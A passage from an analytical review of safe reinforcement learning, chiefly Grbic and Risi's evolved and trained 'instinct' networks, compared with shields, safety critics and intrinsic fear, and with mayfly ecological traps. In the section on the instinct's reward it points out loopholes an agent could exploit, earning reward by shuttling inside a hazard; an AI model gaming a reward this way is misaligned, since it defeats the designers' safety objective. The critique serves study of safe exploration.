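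When s = 0, the learning network's proposal has no effect. Later reward is then unrelated to the proposal, so the network's updates for that state cancel out on average and it learns nothing there. It can only apply what it has learned in other states. The gates in ANML likewise affected both output and learning. In MLIN, s comes from a function that can approach 0 but never reach it, so the learning signal may become very weak but never disappears.

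Research on safety filters has examined a version of this problem. A safety filter replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one, which requires knowing which actions are safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of training with such a filter. The designer can treat it as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, or build it into the policy and calculate gradients through it. The paper proves that both approaches produce identical updates for one family of algorithms with random actions. The analysis does not cover PPO, but the argument from the policy gradient does not depend on which approach the designer chooses.

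Filtering causes a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. The filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, which earns the same reward each time, so the learner cannot distinguish a slightly unsafe proposal from a very unsafe one. In their simulated drone example, the learner's proposals never became safe, and even the filtered action was not the best one available. Designers often respond by subtracting a penalty from the reward, with larger penalties for larger corrections.

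An instinct network with s above 0 avoids complete aliasing because different proposals still produce different movements, but it does not guarantee that those movements are safe. Grbic and Risi's reward also includes no penalty when the instinct network corrects an action. If the instinct network always keeps the agent out of a hazard, the learning network never receives the −10 penalty, so the reward does little to train it to stop proposing steps towards the hazard.

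### What the agents achieved

Grbic and Risi compared MLIN with two other kinds of agent. The first evolved in the same way but had no instinct network. The researchers halved the output of its learning network because this worked significantly better and matched MLIN's average initial modulation value. This made the comparison fairer, since some of MLIN's advantage could otherwise have come from taking smaller steps. The second used plain reinforcement learning, starting from random weights and untuned settings.

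They also tested evolved MLIN agents with the instinct switched off and, separately, with the instinct kept but the evolved learning network replaced by a random one. The table gives the averages over 20 repetitions, with the spread after each.

| Agent | Distance score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| MLIN | −3.9 ± 1.5 | 0.05 ± 0.2 |
| Evolved without an instinct | −11.3 ± 10.4 | 0.03 ± 0.16 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | −13.3 ± 2.4 | 75.9 ± 48.3 |
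| MLIN with the instinct removed | −8.2 ± 0.37 | 8.6 ± 2.0 |
| MLIN with a random learning network | −13.7 ± 2.2 | 33.4 ± 6.6 |

In each test, the agent collected experience for a single update and then made its final attempt. Grbic and Risi give this experience as about 40 attempts, or 4,000 steps. These numbers conflict with their limit of 20 steps per attempt, because 4,000 steps would then take at least 200 attempts. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, an attempt could last 100 steps, and the test used 40 attempts per update. Grbic and Risi say that they followed that procedure, so they probably carried over the figure of 40. The distance scores are consistent with 20 steps, because an agent that stood still for 100 steps would score −63.6.

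MLIN averaged 0.05 violations in 4,000 steps, or one in every 80,000 steps. At that rate, a robot taking ten steps a second would enter a hazard about once every two and a quarter hours of exploration. The paper's abstract claims that the agents learn to reach new targets without entering any hazard. A two-page version, *Safer reinforcement learning through evolved instincts* (2020), claims only that they do so "while minimizing collisions", which describes the result better.

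Plain reinforcement learning is a weak baseline that makes MLIN look good. The plain learner's distance score is slightly worse than that of an agent that never moves, so one update from random weights had taught it nothing useful. Reinforcement learning usually takes many updates. The result shows that MLIN learns from far less experience than a standard learner needs, but it doesn't show how much less.

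The agents that evolved without an instinct are the more informative comparison because they were just as safe. Their average of 0.03 violations is lower than MLIN's, but the difference is meaningless. The average of 20 whole numbers cannot be 0.03, so each of the 20 repetitions probably covered all four goals, making 80 test runs in total. The averages would then correspond to about four violations for MLIN and two for the agents without an instinct.

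Those agents could not reliably reach their goals. Their average of −11.3 is close to the score for standing still, and the spread of 10.4 suggests that some runs scored much lower. With that average, the spread could not have exceeded about 4 if every run had scored between −12.7 and −1.1. Some agents must have walked away from the goal, or else the score includes penalties for entering a hazard during the final attempt. Grbic and Risi write that these agents could not consistently reach the goals without collisions.

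In this experiment, evolved agents with the instinct could learn where to go while staying as safe as those evolved without it. The instinct did not make them safer, because evolution had already made agents safe through the starting weights, the noise and the penalties.

A likely reason is that each agent has one noise setting for each axis, which applies everywhere on the surface. Without an instinct network, evolution can make exploration near a hazard safer only by reducing the noise everywhere or by having the policy keep its distance. Both leave the agent with less information about where the goal is. An instinct network can reduce the noise near hazards and leave it high elsewhere, because the modulation values depend on the agent's position. The paper does not report the noise levels that evolved, so this explanation is a conjecture.

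### What each part contributes

Removing the instinct from an evolved agent increased its violations from 0.05 to 8.6 and lowered its distance score from −3.9 to −8.2, so the instinct helped the agent reach its goals as well as avoid violations. Without the instinct, the agent was still far safer than one with random weights, which means the learning network's starting weights also made it safer. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the instinct's effects, because removing it also restores the steps and the noise to full size, and the learning network had not evolved under those conditions.

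Grbic and Risi's maps of the instinct's contribution confirm that it redirects the agent instead of stopping it. The average movement it added grew over the generations. The final version added a movement across the surface and changed the direction of that movement near the hazards. Unlike a reflex, the instinct is active even when there is no danger nearby.

The test with a random learning network matters most for safety, because it shows whether the instinct can protect an agent that it did not evolve with. The instinct prevented somewhat more than half of the violations. Plain reinforcement learning had 75.9, and the random network with the instinct had 33.4. But the agent still entered a hazard about once every 120 steps, or every 12 seconds for the robot that takes ten steps a second, and it learned nothing useful about its goal. Grbic and Risi are therefore too generous when they conclude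 that the instinct by itself can steer a random policy away from hazards.

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, explain that the earlier instinct did not need the policy's proposed action as an input because it had evolved together with a policy that behaved in a particular way around hazards. The same instinct can fail with another policy. Suppose a hazard lies just to the right, and the evolved learning network usually proposes a cautious step of 0.02 towards it. An instinct with s = 0.6 and an action of −0.03 produces 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.03 = 0, so the agent stops. If a random network proposes a step of 0.10 in the same place, the instinct applies the same correction, and the agent moves 0.048 towards the hazard.

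An instinct that does not receive the learning network's proposed action can protect against every policy only by responding as if every proposal were dangerous. It would have to keep s below 0.5 and push back at full strength near every hazard, even when the proposed step was harmless. The agent would then learn much less in those places and might struggle to pass between two hazards. There was no selection pressure for such an instinct, because no genome had to work with a random learning network after the first generations.

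This weakness could also affect an agent that keeps its own learning network. Each update changes the policy, and after enough updates the policy may differ greatly from the one the instinct evolved with. Grbic and Risi's experiment cannot show whether an agent would stay as safe after many updates. The agent collected all its noisy experience with its inherited weights, learned from it once, and then made a single attempt without noise. The violation counts therefore measure only how safely an agent explores before its first update.

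The test also used the goals and hazards that the agents had evolved with. These were new to each agent, which had to discover the goal during its life, but earlier generations had been selected on them. Since the instinct network receives the agent's coordinates, it could have evolved to push the agent away from certain places without using the range-finders. Showing that the instinct responds to hazards in general would have required a test with the hazards moved.

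### When instincts slow evolution down

Grbic and Risi also ran evolution on a surface without hazards, five times with an instinct and five times without. Agents without an instinct quickly learned the task, while MLIN took more generations. The researchers suggest that evolving two networks at once is harder than evolving one. With nothing to avoid, the instinct can only interfere with the learner's proposed actions until evolution finds harmless settings for it.

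Built-in reflexes can be a handicap even when there is something to avoid. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) compared evolved controllers for small wheeled robots that had to find and stay close to a partner. A recurrent network alone did better than all three versions that added innate reflexes. The obstacle-avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle when the robots were supposed to come together.

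When the researchers let evolution adjust the strength of the reflexes, it weakened the avoidance reflex and the drive to explore, and it stopped obstacles from inhibiting the network. The designers had made these reflexes for a robot working alone, whereas MLIN's instinct evolved in the task it was for. But an evolved instinct would cause the same problem if the agent later met a task in which it had to approach what its ancestors had to avoid. The agent could not weaken the instinct during its life, and a strong instinct would leave the learning network little influence over the outcome.

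### What the outer loop costs

Each generation takes 480 × 4 × 2,000 = 3.84 million steps of experience, plus about 1% more for the final attempts. The paper's text doesn't give the number of generations, so any estimate of when evolution saves as much experience as it uses has to be per generation.

The break-even formula also depends on how much experience each later life saves, which is unknown because the plain learner never reached MLIN's performance. Suppose the plain learner would have needed 100,000 steps for each goal, compared with MLIN's 4,000. Each new goal would then save 96,000 steps, and 40 goals would save as many steps as one generation of evolution used. If evolution ran for 1,000 generations, breaking even would take 40,000 goals, or 240,000 if the plain learner needed only 20,000 steps per goal.

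MLIN also avoided about 76 violations per goal compared with plain reinforcement learning. If one violation counts as 1,000 steps of experience, avoiding them is worth about 76,000 steps per goal. This would offset the steps used to evolve one generation after 51 goals, even if the agent saved no experience. But the agents that evolved without an instinct avoided the same violations and took the same number of steps per generation to evolve, so this saving comes from the outer loop rather than the instinct. The instinct's own benefit is that the agents reach their goals.

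This task also has a much simpler solution. Since there are only four goals, an engineer could train one policy for each in simulation and copy all four into every agent. The agent would try each policy once, which takes at most 80 steps, and keep the one with the highest reward. MLIN would be needed only for a task with too many possible goals for this approach, and Grbic and Risi did not test it on one.

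Evolution also causes accidents, so it has to run in simulation. If the first-generation agents entered hazards as often as the plain learner, they would do so about 73,000 times before any selection took place. The halved steps at the start probably reduce this number. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) explicitly allows violations in the training phase, which typically takes place in a simulator, but not in the real-world test phase.

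That work aims at a stricter standard than MLIN's: exploration that provably stays within the safety constraints on a task the agent has not met before. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) credits an earlier method by Xu and Zhu with a safety guarantee that holds at any time while the agent adapts. MLIN has only a low average over 20 repetitions, with hazards that never moved. Its inventors, Grbic and Risi, said in 2021 that its outer loop took a lot of computation, and they replaced it with an instinct trained by reinforcement learning on a single task.

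## Instincts trained on one task and carried to others

Grbic and Risi replaced MLIN with instinct-regulated reinforcement learning (IR²L). MLIN's outer loop had to run several lifetimes of learning to score each candidate instinct, and its instinct protected a randomly initialized learning network poorly. In IR²L, an engineer trains one instinct network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where violations do no harm, then combines it with a new learning network that starts from random weights and has to learn a different task.

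### Three stages of training

The experiments use Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks that OpenAI built for research on safe exploration. The agent is a dot that can turn and move forwards or backwards on a flat surface, some areas of which are hazards. It has a separate ring of 16 range-finders for each kind of object. Each attempt lasts 1,000 steps.

| Stage | Task | Hazards | Network that chooses the proposal | Instinct network |
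|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach a cylinder | None | Helper network, learning | None |
| 2 | Reach a cylinder | 24 | Helper network, frozen | Learning |
| 3 | Press buttons or push a box | 8 or 20 | New learning network | Frozen |

In the first stage, a helper network learns to reach a green cylinder, which moves to another random place whenever the agent arrives. In the second stage, hazards form a five-by-five grid with the middle one missing, and the agent starts in the gap. The helper has learned nothing about hazards, so it constantly drives into them. Its weights now stay fixed while the instinct network learns to prevent the collisions.

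The helper has to be competent so that it has the kind of collisions a goal-seeking agent would have and makes progress that the instinct can spoil. If the helper made no progress, an instinct could avoid every collision by stopping all movement, and training would not penalise it.

In the third stage, the engineer discards the helper, freezes the instinct and adds a learning network with random weights. Exploration noise goes to whichever network is learning, so the instinct acts with noise in the second stage and without it in the third.

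IR²L combines the two actions as MLIN does, but uses one modulation value, m, for the whole action instead of one for each part.

### Why this instinct receives the proposal

MLIN's instinct could rely on the tendencies of the learning network it evolved with, but IR²L's instinct has to work with an untrained network, so it receives that network's proposed action as an extra input.

Suppose again that a hazard lies just to the right, and that the instinct's own action is a step of 0.03 to the left. If the proposal is a step of size a to the right, the agent stops when

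m = 0.03 / (a + 0.03)

The value of m can be as high as 0.6 for a small proposal of 0.02 but no higher than 0.23 for a proposal of 0.10, and a proposal to move left can pass unchanged. An instinct that doesn't receive the proposal has to use the same m for all three.

The instinct in IR²L receives the proposed action with exploration noise already included, so it can protect the robot while interfering less with exploration. In the maze, the robot risked a fall on about 1 step in 44. An instinct like MLIN's would have to shrink every sideways step to prevent this. An ideal IR²L instinct would change only the dangerous step, so the learning network could explore almost normally.

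The learning network can still use the ordinary policy gradient, because the instinct remains a fixed part of its environment.

In the second stage, the frozen helper acts without noise, so the instinct receives only one proposal for any given observation. It can learn how to respond to the proposal only by comparing situations, for example when the same hazard lies ahead but the cylinder is in another direction. This is a gap because in the third stage a random network may propose anything. Adding some noise to the helper's proposals would have been a simple remedy, but Grbic and Risi don't report trying this. They also don't report a version without the extra input, so we can't tell from their results how much the instinct uses that input.

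### The instinct's reward

The instinct has to prevent violations without taking over the agent's whole life. Its reward at each step expresses that compromise:

r_I = (1 − h·H) · m · r · D

Here r measures the agent's progress toward the cylinder since the last step, and is negative if the agent has moved away. The value of h is 1 if the agent is in a hazard and 0 if it isn't. H and D are constants, which Grbic and Risi set to 100 and 15 after searching over different values.

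The first factor is 1 outside hazards and −99 inside them. Outside hazards, the instinct therefore receives the most reward when the agent is making progress and m is close to 1, which leaves the helper in control. The table gives the reward for some typical steps.

| Step | m | r | Instinct's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, towards the cylinder | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Safe, towards the cylinder | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
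| In a hazard, towards the cylinder | 0.9 | 0.02 | −26.73 |
| In a hazard, towards the cylinder | 0.1 | 0.02 | −2.97 |
| In a hazard, away from the cylinder | 0.9 | −0.02 | 26.73 |
| In a hazard, instinct in full control | 0 | any | 0 |

H determines how much risk the instinct should accept. Suppose the agent is approaching the cylinder and its next step has a probability p of ending in a hazard. The expected reward for that step is m · r · D · (1 − p·H), which is positive only if p is less than 1/H. With H = 100, an instinct that maximised only the next step's reward would leave the helper in control when p is below 1% and take over when it is higher. This is only a rough guide, because m also affects where the agent goes and the training accounts for later steps.

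The paper describes D as a way to amplify the contribution of r. As printed, though, D multiplies the penalty and the gain equally, so it cannot change which behaviour scores highest and can at most affect how training proceeds.

The last two rows of the table are odder. A step away from the cylinder inside a hazard earns a large positive reward, because two negative factors multiply to a positive one. A violation also brings no penalty when the instinct is in full control, even though that is when the instinct is most responsible for it. An agent could exploit both by moving back and forth within a hazard. Retreating by 0.02 with m = 0.4 would earn 11.88, and returning with m = 0 would bring no penalty.

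Whether this was a flaw in the experiment depends on what the program computed. The paper mentions clipping only for m, which the program keeps between 0 and 1. If the program also replaced negative values of r with zero, retreating inside a hazard would earn no reward, but violations with m = 0 would still go unpenalized. The formula appears unchanged in *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022), the final report of the research project behind IR²L.

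The trained instincts did avoid hazards, so these loopholes evidently didn't dominate the training. This is probably because the helper nearly always moves towards the cylinder, so most of the collisions it causes come with a positive r and receive the intended penalty. Anyone who reuses the method could close the loopholes by subtracting the penalty instead of multiplying by it, as in m · r · D − h · H, with a new value for H. Every violation would then carry the same penalty, whichever network was in control.

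### Transfer to buttons and boxes

The first test task, Buttons, has four buttons and eight hazards in random positions. The agent has to press the correct button, and then another one becomes correct. In the original Safety Gym, the same range-finders detect the cylinder and the correct button, so a network that had learned to reach the cylinder could have done Buttons straight away. Grbic and Risi gave the buttons their own range-finders to make the agent learn something new. In the second task, Push, the agent starts to the left of a grid of 20 hazards and has to cross it to push a box into a target area on the right.

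They compared IR²L with two agents that have no instinct. One starts from random weights. The other has a single network that first trains on the cylinder task with hazards and then continues to learn on the new task. This pre-trained agent is the more interesting comparison because it has had a chance to learn caution, but in weights that keep changing. All three agents receive a penalty for each violation, 1 on Buttons and 10 on Push. The researchers chose these values to suit the agents without an instinct.

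Each agent trained for 300 rounds of 215 attempts, or 64.5 million steps, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. The median IR²L run had 608 violations on Buttons. The paper gives only box plots for the other two agents, on axes that extend to 60,000 violations for Buttons and 300,000 for Push. If a run without an instinct came near the top of the Buttons axis, the instinct would have prevented about 99% of its violations. On Push, IR²L avoided the hazards almost completely, while both other agents had large spikes in violations.

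On both tasks, random weights were the most dangerous, pre-trained weights were considerably safer, and the frozen instinct was the safest. This supports putting caution in a part of the agent that does not learn, but it doesn't show why that works. The pre-trained agent may have lost its caution as its weights changed, or it may have kept its caution and entered hazards because of exploration noise. Comparing its number of violations before the first update with the number made later at the same noise level would distinguish these explanations.

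The researchers tested the finished agents on 50 attempts and counted only the task reward. On Buttons, IR²L agents moved more carefully and earned slightly less than the other two. Some could not move when hazards blocked the path to the correct button. On Push, the median reward was similar for all three, although the pre-trained agent did better in some attempts.

The published benchmarks for Safety Gym suggest that such a small loss of reward is unusual. According to Grbic and Risi, methods without safety constraints average a reward of 25 on the standard Buttons task, with 200 violations per attempt. Methods with constraints reduce the violations to 25, but their reward falls to between 0 and 5. The comparison is loose, because the standard task has additional obstacles and the constrained methods had no earlier training in a simulator where mistakes were harmless.

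The same benchmarks also give reason to doubt the violation counts. Even a run at the top of the Buttons axis would average less than one violation per attempt over the 64,500 attempts in training, far fewer than the constrained methods achieve on the standard task. The other obstacles may account for some of this difference, and the plotted totals may also cover only some of the attempts. The comparison between the three agents is therefore more trustworthy than any absolute rate. If the count is right, 608 violations in 64.5 million steps is one in about 106,000, or one about every three hours for a robot that takes ten steps a second.

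The test is limited as evidence that an instinct can be reused. The hazards in Push form a grid much like the one the instinct trained on, so only Buttons tests a different arrangement, and it has a third as many hazards. The paper also doesn't specify whether the ten runs shared one trained instinct or each used a separate one. If they shared one, the results show that a good instinct can protect many learners, but not how reliably training produces a good instinct.

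### What was lost with the outer loop

Training the instinct took another 64.5 million steps, as much experience as about 17 generations of MLIN's evolution, not counting the helper's training. MLIN's task was much simpler, so this comparison doesn't show which method would need less training on the same problem. It does show that IR²L's training is short only compared with a long evolutionary run.

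MLIN's agents could learn where their goal was from about 4,000 steps because evolution had also prepared the learning network. In IR²L, the learning network starts untrained and trains for 64.5 million steps, the same number as the agents without an instinct. At ten steps a second, that would take a robot 75 days. The instinct makes training safer, but there is no evidence that it makes training shorter.

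In the break-even formula, C_scratch and C_adapt are now about equal, so the violations the instinct prevents must justify its training. If it prevents 10,000 violations on the first new task, it breaks even within that task as long as the harm from one violation is equivalent to at least 6,450 simulated steps. A physical robot that could injure someone would easily meet this condition.

Grbic and Risi planned to try the instinct next in CARLA, a driving simulator. Pilly describes its use in STELLAR, a project at HRL Laboratories that combined eleven mechanisms for lifelong learning in one system. The team added the instinct network to its simulated driver fifteen months into the second phase. The enlarged system did better than an earlier version, but the team had also added two other mechanisms, so the improvement can't be credited to the instinct. Six months later, for an evaluation in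 a different environment, the team left the instinct out because there had been no training before deployment. An instinct of this kind can be used only after it has been trained in a suitable simulator.

### Other ways to know what is dangerous

For IR²L, a person must first define danger by choosing the states in which the simulator sets h to 1. The instinct then learns from experience, in the second stage, which actions lead to those states, so the designer doesn't have to specify them. Other protective modules differ in what the designer specifies and what the module learns.

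A shield requires the designer to supply more. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time such as "the agent never enters a hazard". They add an abstraction, a simplified model of how the environment responds to actions. A program builds the shield from these, and the shield overrides any action that would violate the specification.

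It isn't enough to block the last step into a hazard, since by then it may be too late to stop. For the simplest specification, never entering a hazard, a program can find the safe states by working backwards:

W₀ = all states that are not hazards

Wₖ₊₁ = the states in Wₖ with at least one action after which every possible next state is in Wₖ

The program repeats the second line until the set stops shrinking, and the shield then permits only actions that keep the agent inside the final set. For example, suppose a cart is on a track that ends at a drop. At each step it can change its speed by at most one, and it then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. At speed 3 with two free cells ahead, the cart isn't in a hazard yet but can't avoid one, because it uses up both cells when it slows to 2 and goes over the drop when it slows to 1. It needs three free cells. A shield would therefore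 stop a cart at speed 2 with four free cells from accelerating, since it would then have a speed of 3 and only one free cell.

If the abstraction is correct, the agent commits no violations, even before it has learned anything. The shield does not depend on how the learner works, so it can't fail as MLIN's instinct did when a new learner behaved differently. In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded agents always performed at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned better. The main drawback they name is that someone has to provide an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Building that model is easy for a cart on a track, but for a robot in a crowded kitchen it may be harder than the task itself.

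A safety critic estimates from data how dangerous each action is. Grbic and Risi describe a version by Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) that learns beforehand, from the experience of a random policy, to predict how likely an action is to lead to a violation. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the agent's probability of taking that action becomes zero. Grbic and Risi consider this suitable for discrete actions, where a program can check every option. With continuous actions, the program would have to sample candidates and discard the risky ones.

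A critic of this kind is biased by its training, because its estimate covers both the action and whatever the random policy would have done afterwards. A random walker near an edge often falls, so the critic may rule out positions that a careful agent could occupy safely. IR²L's instinct has a different bias because it was trained with a helper that heads straight for a goal, so it may work less well with an agent that wanders.

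Intrinsic fear (Lipton and colleagues, 2016) trains a separate module on labelled examples to predict the probability of a catastrophe. It includes this prediction in the objective of Q-learning, a method in which the agent estimates the long-term value of each action, so the agent values dangerous situations less and learns to avoid them. This is closer to the innate evaluation in Ackley and Littman's agents than to an instinct network, because nothing intercepts a dangerous action. The prediction is most useful later, when catastrophes have become rare in the agent's own experience and it might otherwise forget them.

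| Module | Source of its knowledge of danger | What it does | Actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR²L's instinct | Violations during training on one simulated task | Mixes its own action into the proposal | Continuous | None |
| Shield | A written specification and a model of the environment | Overrides unsafe actions | Usually a finite set | No violations if the model is correct |
| Safety critic | Violations by a random policy | Rules out actions above a risk threshold | Usually discrete | None, because the estimates may be wrong |
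| Intrinsic fear | Labelled examples of catastrophes | Lowers the value of dangerous situations | Discrete | None |

The table suggests that a shield is the better choice if an accurate model of the hazards exists, because it gives a guarantee and requires no training. An instinct becomes attractive when a designer can recognise a violation but can't write down everything that leads to one, and when the actions are continuous.

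An agent that recognises danger may still fail to find a safe alternative in time. STELLAR also included a reflex module that predicts the near future and, if the predicted outcome is fatal, searches for a short series of actions that avoids it. Pilly reports a test on the video game Space Invaders with a perfect predictor, a second copy of the game in which the module could test actions. During the first 25,000 rounds of training, agents with reflexes died only about 25% less often than those without, with three runs of each. Since the predictions were perfect, either the search was the weak point or many of the deaths had become unavoidable by the time the module intervened.

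### Shields that adapt

Much recent work on protective modules tries to relax the assumption that the designer knows the right specification in advance. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) deals with specifications that contain parameters. A designer might require a robot to keep a certain distance from an obstacle without knowing where the obstacle will be. A dynamic shield can adjust when the missing value becomes known. The paper's references show that the field has expanded since 2017 to include shields for agents that observe only part of their surroundings, agents whose observations arrive late, and groups of agents.

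Shields can also be too restrictive. A specification can keep an agent safe by preventing it from ever reaching its goal, just as some IR²L agents got stuck between hazards. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem for GR(1) specifications, which have the form "if the environment keeps to these assumptions, the agent must meet these requirements". The method repairs a specification so that the shield preserves liveness, the requirement that something good eventually happens, and the agent can still make progress. IR²L's reward addresses the same conflict with the factor m · r, which rewards the instinct for letting the agent advance but cannot ensure that it does.

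Unlike a fixed shield, a shield that adapts needs some way to keep its changes safe. A dynamic shield has one as long as every value its parameters can take was part of the original design. A repaired specification is only as reliable as the evidence that prompted the repair. IR²L avoids the risk of unsafe changes by freezing the instinct, but this assumes that hazards look the same in every task.

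Randomness in the environment is a second obstacle to guarantees. In a doctoral thesis, Fiorino tested a safety filter that eliminated unsafe interactions during training in a navigation task where every action had a predictable result. In a biomedical control problem with random influences, the filter reduced them considerably but did not eliminate them. The agents' rewards did not fall in either case. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* seeks to prove safety after training, whereas IR²L provides only a count of the violations that occurred.

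## The safety argument for fixed instincts, premise by premise

The argument for freezing an instinct is that learning can then change what the agent proposes to do, but not the instinct itself. If the instinct keeps the agent out of danger on the first day, it should therefore do so on every later day, whatever the learning network has learned.

This conclusion depends on six premises:

1. The dangers in deployment are the ones that shaped the instinct in the outer loop.
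2. The instinct's inputs distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones.
3. Someone can afford the accidents from which the instinct is made.
4. The instinct works beside a learning network that it did not develop with.
5. Harm can arise only through the actions that the instinct corrects.
6. Avoiding the danger never conflicts with the task.

Some of the argument's premises are explicit assumptions in the experiments. In 2020, Grbic and Risi assumed that the hazardous states are the same in every task. For IR²L, they also assumed that hazards always look the same to the agent and that the instinct can be trained where violations are acceptable.

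The third and sixth premises concern the drawbacks of an instinct. The other four determine how much it protects, and shortfalls in them compound. Suppose an instinct was trained on 90% of the dangers, can detect 90% of those, responds correctly to 90% of the learning network's outputs, and controls the responsible action in 90% of cases. If these figures are independent, it prevents 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of accidents. Even if it responded correctly to every output of the learning network, it would prevent only about 73%.

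### When the world no longer matches the instinct

An ecological trap occurs when a change in the environment leads animals to prefer a harmful place because a once reliable cue now points to it. Mayflies are a well-documented case. They grow up in water, live only briefly as adults, and lay their eggs on the surface of streams and rivers. They find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects, whose waves vibrate mainly from side to side. According to *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, water bodies are the main source of polarised light on the earth's surface, so the cue served mayflies well.

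Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied mayflies that left a creek near Budapest to mate and lay eggs on a nearby road. They spread sheets of different materials on the asphalt and counted the insects that landed. At the peak of one evening, 166 mayflies landed within 30 seconds on a 10 cm square of shiny black plastic, and none landed on white plastic or aluminium foil.

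| Surface | Degree of polarisation | Mayflies attracted |
|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 55% | Very many |
| Dry asphalt | 31% | Many |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 15% | A few |
| Matt black cloth | 9% | Almost none |
| Shiny white plastic | 8% | Almost none |
| Matt white cloth | 3% | Almost none |
| Aluminium foil | 3% | Almost none |

Heat, smell and darkness don't explain the attraction. The sheets were equally warm, the black and white plastics were the same material and so presumably smelled the same, and the matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, which turned the polarisation vertical, the mayflies ignored it. The asphalt even gave a more uniform signal than the rippling creek. Each female's packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, all of which die if she lays them on the road.

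Two such responses can also reinforce each other. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) reports that females of another mayfly species flew up the Danube at night until they reached a bridge. The lamps drew them up from the river, and the lamplit asphalt resembled water, so they laid their eggs on it and died.

This problem can also affect an instinct for avoiding hazards, because MLIN's instinct moves the agent and so can do worse than fail to react to an unfamiliar danger. Suppose the instinct pushes left near a certain place, with an action of −0.10 and a modulation value of 0.2, and the hazard is now on the left. Even if the learning network has learned this and outputs a full step of 0.10 to the right, the agent moves 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.06, towards the hazard. The same weighting that protects a good instinct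 from a bad learner therefore prevents a good learner from correcting the instinct when it is wrong.

How often this would happen is hard to judge from animals, because traps don't catch every species that could fall into them. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, put out trays with and without water, and with strong and weak polarisation, at four sites in Mexico. Most of the species present were not attracted to the traps. One explanation the researchers offer is that the insects prioritise other cues, which would be a reason to build instincts that rely on several independent signals. But 130 of the 136 insects were male, so the study provides little evidence about where females lay their eggs.

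The damage also depends on how often an instinct misfires, how harmful each misfire is and how strongly the instinct pushes the agent. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) models linked animal populations and finds that traps are most severe when they are common, very harmful and highly attractive. An engineer could look for similar faults in an instinct by searching for common situations in which it pushes the agent strongly towards harmful behaviour.

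### What the instinct can perceive

Grbic and Risi solved most of the perception problem in advance by giving both MLIN and IR²L sensors that detect only hazards. For IR²L, they also shortened the sensors' range, because readings from many distant hazards would have overwhelmed the network. A simulator can provide such sensors because it stores the location of every hazard. A real robot would first have to recognise hazards in camera images or other raw data, and mistakes at this step would make the instinct act wrongly.

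A useful instinct also has to detect when the agent is too close to a hazard, as a shield does for the cart near the drop. Recognising that the agent could reach the hazard isn't enough. Grbic and Risi's first paper defines a hazard's neighbourhood as all the states from which some sequence of actions could lead into the hazard, and on their small surface that includes every position the agent can walk from.

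A fixed response also contains a fixed estimate of how common danger is. Suppose a certain reading comes from a dangerous situation once in 1,000 times, and an accident is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. Intervening is worthwhile only if the danger is more frequent than 1 in 100, so a well-trained instinct lets the agent proceed. If the hazards and their appearance stay the same but the reading later comes from danger once in 10 times, the instinct still lets the agent proceed, even though it should now intervene.

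Some harms, such as bad advice, produce no characteristic sensor reading. Whether a fixed circuit can refer to concepts that only the learning network has acquired is a separate problem.

### Who pays for the accidents

An instinct to avoid a danger forms because some agents ran into it, and in nature the population loses members in the process. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* gives the example of animals exposed to a lethal chemical, where only those with a protective mutation survive to reproduce. The worse the initial match between the population and its new environment, the faster the population declines at first.

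A simulator removes this problem only for dangers that someone has put into it, and even then rare dangers remain difficult. MLIN's outer loop tests 480 genomes on four goals, which makes 1,920 lives per generation. A catastrophe that strikes one life in a million would appear about once in 521 generations. It would lower the score of a single genome, which is far too little for selection to produce a defence. The designer can make the catastrophe more frequent in the simulator, but has to think of it first, so the instincts get no training on accidents that nobody foresees.

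### An unfamiliar learning network

MLIN's instinct did poorly on this premise, since an agent with its instinct and a random learning network still committed 33.4 violations on average. IR²L's instinct did much better, keeping violations low from the start and throughout 300 rounds of updates, during which the learning network changed a great deal. According to Grbic and Risi, a policy's mean action lies between −0.1 and 0.1 on each axis, and the noise starts with a standard deviation of 0.6. The frozen helper acted without noise during the instinct's training, so all its proposals stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. If the program uses the printed settings and doesn't clip the proposals, about 87% of a new learner's first proposals on each axis fall outside that range, which makes IR²L's result more impressive.

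This is the best evidence for the premise, but it comes from learners whose reward included a penalty for each violation, so learning and instinct both acted to reduce violations. If the reward has no such penalty and risky behaviour brings more reward, each update makes that behaviour more frequent wherever the instinct permits it. Counting violations when the instinct is paired with a random policy can't reveal this, because a random policy doesn't learn to favour the risky actions that the instinct fails to block.

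### Harm through other channels

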